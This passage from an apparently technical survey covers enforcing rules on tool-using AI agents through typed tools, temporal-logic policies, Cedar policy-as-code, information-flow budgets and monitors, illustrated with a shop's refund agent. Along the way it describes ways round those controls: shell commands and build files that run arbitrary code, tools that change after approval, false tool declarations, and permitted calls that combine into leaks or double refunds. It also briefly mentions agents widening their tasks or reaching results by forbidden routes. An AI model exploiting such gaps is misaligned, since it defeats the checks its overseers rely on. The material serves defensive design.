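Most of these tests come from settings that suit types well, with a modest set of specialized tools and a written policy. Such settings may be uncommon. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 public tools for the Model Context Protocol, published between November 2024 and February 2026, and estimated their use from download counts. Software development and other IT work account for 90% of server downloads, while business management, finance and customer service account for 5%. The true share of customer service is probably higher, because a shop's own refund tool would rarely be public.

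Stein also separated narrow tools, such as one that transfers a particular currency, from general-purpose tools, which give access to an unrestricted environment such as a web browser or a machine that runs any code. General-purpose tools make up 14.3% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50% over the period. Tools that can change something, rather than only read or analyse, accounted for 94% of the general-purpose downloads.

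These figures are approximate. Downloads count installations rather than calls, and only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had download data. A language model assigned the labels, and human experts agreed with it on generality 72% of the time. Even so, a large part of agent work uses tools whose effects depend almost entirely on the input the model gives them.

### The shell problem

The extreme case is a shell, a program that runs whatever text command it receives. As a tool, its type would be:

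```
run : Command → Text | {crm, orders, chat, pay, mail, files, network, ...}
```

The `run` tool accepts any string as input, and its effect set contains everything the machine can reach. If the refund agent had this tool, a checker would have to either reject nearly every program that used it or accept them all and give up rule (d). Stein makes the same point by comparing a currency transfer tool, which has a clear risk profile, with a browser, which can download either a file the task needs or malware.

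A developer could replace the shell with a list of typed commands, but would have to work out what each command needs and what it changes. The system in *Caruca* (2025) derives this by running a command, recording its requests to the operating system, and comparing the files before and after. It has to do this for each way of invoking a command, because the options can change the effect. For example, `find` lists files, but `find -delete` removes them. The results cover only the invocations somebody tried.

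Some commands have no fixed effect. `python` does whatever its script does, so including it in the list of permitted commands makes the list as permissive as the original shell, while leaving it out loses much of what made the shell useful. Commands that look harmless can have the same problem. Odersky and colleagues give `sbt`, a build tool for Scala, as an example of a safe command to permit, but `sbt` executes the project's build file. An agent that is allowed to edit that file and run `sbt` can therefore run any code unless a sandbox stops it.

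Studies disagree about how much agents lose when they give up general-purpose tools. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, found that agents with only a terminal and a file system matched or beat more complex agents, including ones with specialized tools, at a fraction of the cost. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), however, reports that agents with the right specialized tools beat agents with a text-based browser by 13.79 percentage points on average. The difference between the general-purpose interfaces may explain the conflict. From a terminal, an agent can write code that calls a company's programming interface directly, while a browser agent has to work through pages designed for people. Specialized tools may therefore help only when the general-purpose alternative is clumsy. TACIT's only loss, on software issues, fits this explanation,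 since Odersky and colleagues attribute it to shell habits that are awkward to express in their library.

Another option is to leave the command untyped and restrict the machine it runs on. In a sandbox that contains one project folder and has no network, `run` has the effect {project files}, whatever the command. This makes the type informative again, but the agent can no longer install a package or call an outside service, which is how Bechard and colleagues' agents did their work.

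### Making room for exceptions

The shop could let the agent request permissions as needed. TACIT's permission blocks work this way, and the library checks each request against a list. A fixed list still wouldn't help the customer with the closed card. The agent can do more if a person answers each request, but people who have to confirm many actions tend to stop reading the requests. Stein expects this burden to grow as general-purpose tools spread, because their calls need more review.

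A better solution for the closed card is to build an exception into the protocol. The `refund` tool could return the label `account_closed`, which leads to a state where the agent can ask a supervisor to allow another payment method. If the supervisor agrees, the customer confirms the new method and the agent pays. The label should come from the payment service, because otherwise a customer could get the money sent to somebody else's account by claiming that the card no longer worked. Asking a supervisor takes up their time and makes the customer wait. Built-in exceptions also cover only the cases that somebody foresaw, so the protocol still needs a way to hand any other case to a person.

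A model could instead generate a type for each task, as CapScope does when it proposes permissions from the user's request. A type made for one customer can allow what that customer needs without loosening the rules for everyone. But the shop must trust the generator, and a false claim in the request could widen the permissions. Odersky and colleagues assume that people review a generated set of tools before an agent starts. That is realistic for a new set of tools, but not for every conversation.

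Reusing one specification is also cheaper. Anand and colleagues translated each manual once, with a $100-a-month Claude subscription. After that, the most expensive model they used to interpret requests and results cost between 0.3 and 1.2 cents per task. A shop that generated a new type for each customer would have to repeat part of the translation every time.

### Training a model on the rules

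A guard reduces a model's usefulness less when the model already follows the protocol, because the guard seldom has to intervene. Elkoussy and Perez used their compliance score to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 300 short procedures. The tools had names such as `tool_a` and did simple arithmetic, so a model could get the right answer only by calling them properly. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from the correct answer and a quarter from similarity to a reference trace.

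| Test tasks | Correct answers | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|
| 39 with procedures not in the training set | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.63 → 0.80 |
| 39 with unfamiliar tool names | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.65 → 0.77 |
| 360 from the full benchmark | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.56 → 0.78 |

On the full benchmark, the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The model had evidently learned more than a list of tool names. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the compliance score, because training also rewarded correct answers and resemblance to the reference. It tested one small model with artificial tools, and the trained model still failed every task in the hardest category, nested loops with branches. Someone also has to write the rules. Elkoussy and Perez could generate them automatically only because they had a reference trace for every task.

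That reference trace can bring back over-restriction. Before any training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of the benchmark tasks correctly but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Elkoussy and Perez interpret such violations as shortcuts, such as making several calls at once when the procedure requires them in sequence. Some are probably real faults, but when the rules come from a single example run, a harmless change of order also counts as a violation, and training on the score would teach the model to avoid it. For the refund agent, if the reference trace doesn't include rereading the order after the customer says yes, training would teach the agent to skip that step, even though the shop wants it as a precaution.

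## How can one know that the types state the right rules?

A shop can prove that its checker is sound, meaning that every accepted program obeys its type, and still pay refunds it never meant to pay. No proof can settle whether the type expresses what the shop intended, or whether those intentions are enough to prevent harm, because the intentions exist only in people's heads and in ordinary English.

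### Mistakes in temporal logic

Even specialists often write formal rules that mean something other than they intended. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested how well people understand linear temporal logic, the notation MENTOR uses for rules about order. The participants were students from a university logic course and researchers who had used the logic before, most of them in formal methods. The table shows the share of wrong answers:

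| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

The students could check their formulas for syntax errors but were not supposed to test what the formulas meant, so the usual tools might have caught some of these mistakes.

The most common mistake in writing formulas involved G, the operator for "always", which participants usually left out. The same slip is easy to make with rule (b), which allows a refund only immediately after the customer's yes:

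```
Correct:  ¬refund ∧ G(X refund → confirmed)
Faulty:   ¬refund ∧  (X refund → confirmed)
```

X means "at the next step". Without G, the second part applies only at the first step, so the formula restricts only the first two calls. It accepts the trace "look up, read order, refund", in which nobody asked the customer anything.

If we ignore rule (a) and treat every confirmation as a yes, 109 of the 256 sequences of four calls obey rule (b), but the faulty formula accepts 160. The formula is correct on every trace of one or two calls, so a developer who tested only traces that short would miss the error.

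### Rules that a model translates

Company policies can contain dozens of rules in English, and a language model can translate them into formal rules faster than a person can. Amazon offers this translation for its agent platform, including for rules about the order of tool calls.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a pipeline that produces rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access permissions. One model writes candidate rules. Cedar's tools check them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a second model judges whether they match the English instructions. The first model then revises the rules until they pass.

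The test case was an 88-rule policy for agents that read and write medical records. Other researchers had already coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through the Cedar rules. Across six test conditions, the Cedar rules would have blocked 94% to 100% of the runs that tried to write to a record. In one condition, which used ordinary tasks, the hand-coded rules were already active and found no violations, but the Cedar rules would have blocked 85 of the 86 runs with a write.

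Mondl and colleagues attribute the extra blocks to their rules covering more of the policy. That may be true, but a policy that forbade all writes would score 100%. They measured coverage but not usefulness, so the figures don't show how many of the blocked writes were legitimate.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes two duties of a translator. Coverage means that the formal policy represents every relevant requirement, and faithfulness means that a requirement justifies every formal rule. The Cedar rules that Mondl and colleagues published have a gap of each kind:

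- The policy forbids writes unless the user has confirmed "the exact intended content". The Cedar rule requires only that the agent restated the patient's identity and that the user then confirmed. An agent could get that confirmation and record any dose.
- One rule requires any stated priority on a service order to be "stat", meaning urgent. A model copied it from the earlier researchers' server code, to make the comparison with their system fair. The written policy forbids urgent priority unless the user asks for it, so an agent can't state any priority on a routine order. A check for rules that nothing can satisfy would miss this conflict, because an urgent order satisfies both.

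Cedar also evaluates each request without reference to earlier ones, so a separate program has to work out facts about the conversation, such as whether the user has confirmed, and pass them to Cedar. What the policy allows therefore depends partly on that program, which Cedar's tools don't check.

To catch such gaps, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes a procedure in which developers number the requirements, trace each rule to its source and translate the rules back into English. They also compare the rules' verdicts on recorded runs with those of a model that reads the English policy, and investigate every disagreement. Agreement shows only that the rules match the model's reading, which could contain the same mistake. Anand and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a successful run of MENTOR's translation loop doesn't prove that the rules capture every requirement.

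### Did the customer agree?

Even the correct formula for rule (b) contains the term `confirmed`, and something has to determine when that term is true. Connecting a formal term to facts in the world is called grounding. If the harness asks a customer, "Refund 60 for order W1042?", it could determine whether the customer agrees by searching the reply for a keyword, asking a language model to label the reply, or showing a button.

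| Customer's response | Keyword test for "yes" | Labelling model | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, but not that order" | agreed (wrong) | probably not agreed | not agreed |
| "Go ahead" | not agreed (wrong) | probably agreed | not agreed until the customer clicks |
| Clicks without reading | (no text to test) | (no text to label) | agreed (perhaps wrong) |

Keyword tests fail predictably, as Concordat's test for a "yes" did. Mondl and colleagues' program has the same weakness. It records an allergy check as confirmed if an earlier message from the user matches a pattern with words such as "checked", "reviewed" or "none". Depending on the exact pattern, "I haven't checked" could count as confirmation.

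A labelling model handles such phrases better, but its mistakes are harder to predict. MENTOR's results in one domain fell sharply when a weaker model did the labelling. A labelling model can also treat a false statement as true, for example when a refund needs a supervisor's approval and a customer writes that the supervisor has already agreed.

A button is the most reliable of the three because the harness can tie each click to one order, amount and card. The harness should generate the button's text from the call's arguments, because if the model writes the text, the customer may approve 60 while the call pays 600. A click still doesn't show who clicked or whether they understood the question, and the button isn't available over the phone.

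Whichever method the shop chooses, it should treat an unclear answer as a no, because asking the customer one more question does less harm than acting on a mistaken yes, which costs somebody money.

### Tools with the wrong label

A static check also relies on what each tool declares about itself, so a false declaration, like a false MCP hint, can let through a program that breaks rule (d).

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, measured how much depends on these declarations. ChainCaps sits between an agent and its tools and gives every piece of data a budget, which is the set of destinations the data may still reach. When a tool t combines inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the output's budget is

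B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where Pass(t) is the largest budget that t's declaration allows for its output. If an order may appear only on the staff's screen and courier prices may also go out by email, a summary of both may appear only on the screen. Jiang and colleagues proved that data can't gain a destination this way. Unless someone grants an exception, ChainCaps allows a call only if every source of the data permitted that destination from the start.

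The theorem holds for whatever budgets the developers declare. If they forget to mark orders as internal, an order's first budget includes email, and ChainCaps allows the leak. Jiang and colleagues compared declarations of different quality:

| Declarations | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| By experts | 100% | 100% |
| With a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

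The naive declarations let most attacks through and blocked half of the legitimate work. The checklist's result is encouraging because most organizations could use a checklist without hiring an expert.

A declaration can also become false. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, list attacks in which a tool behaves well until the user approves it and then changes. In a slower version, a server adds powers over many sessions, each addition too small to cause concern. None of the three security benchmarks they compared fully covers either attack.

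After each declared change, the harness should recheck stored programs and compare the new declaration with the one a person originally reviewed. Comparing it only with the previous version may miss a large change made in small steps.

### Legal calls that add up to harm

Suppose a customer who paid 60 for an order asks for a refund, confirms it and receives 60, then repeats the process and receives another 60. The agent looked up the customer first, each refund came directly after a confirmation, and both went to the original card. All five of the shop's rules allow this, because none of them limits the total. The shop would lose 60 even if the translation were perfect and the grounding correct.

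*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in long tasks. An agent recovering from an error may widen its task from one account to every account while still using a permitted tool, and a check on each call can approve every step. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives an example of a leak through two permitted calls, a database query followed by an update to a GitHub project.

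Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this observation into a theorem about capabilities, which here means anything a system is able to do. A rule (S, T) means that a system with all the capabilities in S also gains those in T. The closure cl(A) contains everything a system can reach from the set A by applying such rules repeatedly. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, A is safe when cl(A) ∩ F = ∅. The theorem states that two safe sets can have an unsafe union:

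There are sets A and B such that cl(A) ∩ F = ∅ and cl(B) ∩ F = ∅, but cl(A ∪ B) ∩ F ≠ ∅.

One example proves that combining two safe sets of actions can produce an unsafe one. Let A = {read orders} and B = {send email}, and suppose the only rule is that the two actions together give {leak orders}, which is forbidden. Neither set triggers the rule alone, but their union does.

Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew of such effects. Of 900 recorded runs from two benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This shows that such steps are common, but not that those runs were dangerous.

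The theorem is a good reason not to assume that agents approved one by one are safe together. Their combination can still be checked, because Spera's algorithm computes the closure of the joint set in time proportional to the size of the rules.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to protocols over whole traces, because capabilities in Spera's model are unordered and never expire, but a similar failure can occur. Suppose the rule is that no agent may send an email after any agent has read an order. One agent only reads an order (r), and another only sends an email (m). Each obeys the rule on its own, but together they can produce the trace rm, which breaks it. A separate monitor for each agent would allow both actions. A single monitor for the joint trace would block the email in rm and allow the harmless trace mr. Spera's test would reject the pair of agents whichever acts first, because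 it ignores the sequence of actions.

Combining rules is safer than combining agents. If two monitors check the same trace and both must approve every call, each accepted trace obeys both rules, although the agent may be left with no legal way to finish. ChainCaps' theorem holds for the same reason, since intersecting budgets can only shrink them.

A protocol over whole traces therefore avoids the problem for the calls it covers and the harms somebody has specified. The shop could limit the total refunded for each order. But if the monitor resets with each conversation, the customer can get the second refund in a new one.

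A second paper shows how easily a specification can differ from what its author believes about it. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026) applies the theorem to a telephone company and presents a billing agent as safe on its own. That agent can classify requests, look up customers and read billing history. Under the paper's rules, the first two capabilities together give access to payment data, and payment data with billing history gives bulk export of accounts, which is forbidden. The agent can therefore reach the forbidden capability alone. Running Spera's algorithm on these rules would have exposed the mistake.

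### Testing the rules on cases

The shop's staff can judge whether a particular conversation was acceptable without knowing any logic. In Greenman and colleagues' study, participants also judged whether given traces satisfied given formulas, and only 82 of 728 answers (11%) revealed a misconception. Guessing helped, because the questions had yes-or-no answers, but the result suggests that people handle concrete traces better than formulas.

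The next table applies rule (b) and two mistranslations of it to five traces. One mistranslation leaves out "always", and the other accepts any earlier yes. Every confirmation in the traces is a yes.

| Trace | Rule (b) | Without "always" | Any earlier yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up, confirm, refund | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Look up, refund | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Look up, read order, refund | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
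| Look up, confirm, refund, refund | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Look up, confirm, read order, refund | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

A developer would probably think of the first two traces, but they expose neither mistake. The last two expose both. But staff might label the final trace as acceptable, because they sometimes reread an order before paying. In that case the translation is right and rule (b) is stricter than the shop wants. At least two staff members should label each trace before they see any formal verdict. If they disagree, the English rule is probably ambiguous.

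Reviewing the protocol as a diagram can reveal mistakes that no test trace covers. In the state machine for the formula without "always", two calls lead to a state that allows every later call, including a refund, and that the machine never leaves. A reviewer who overlooked the missing "always" operator (G) in the formula would probably notice that state in the diagram. This works only for small protocols, since nobody can review a diagram with a thousand states.

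Once the agent is in use, the shop can compare the monitor's verdicts with what happened afterwards. If staff often have to reverse refunds that the monitor allowed, a rule is probably missing or too weak. If they often approve refunds by hand after the monitor blocked them, a rule is probably too strict. Blocked refunds leave no outcome to compare, so somebody has to review a sample of them.

Outcomes can't replace labelled traces, because an agent can reach the right result by a forbidden route, as some did in Sikaroudi's airline tests. But outcomes can reveal harms that nobody thought to forbid. In the case of the double refund, the shop's accounts would show that the customer got back more than they had paid for the order, but only after the money was gone.
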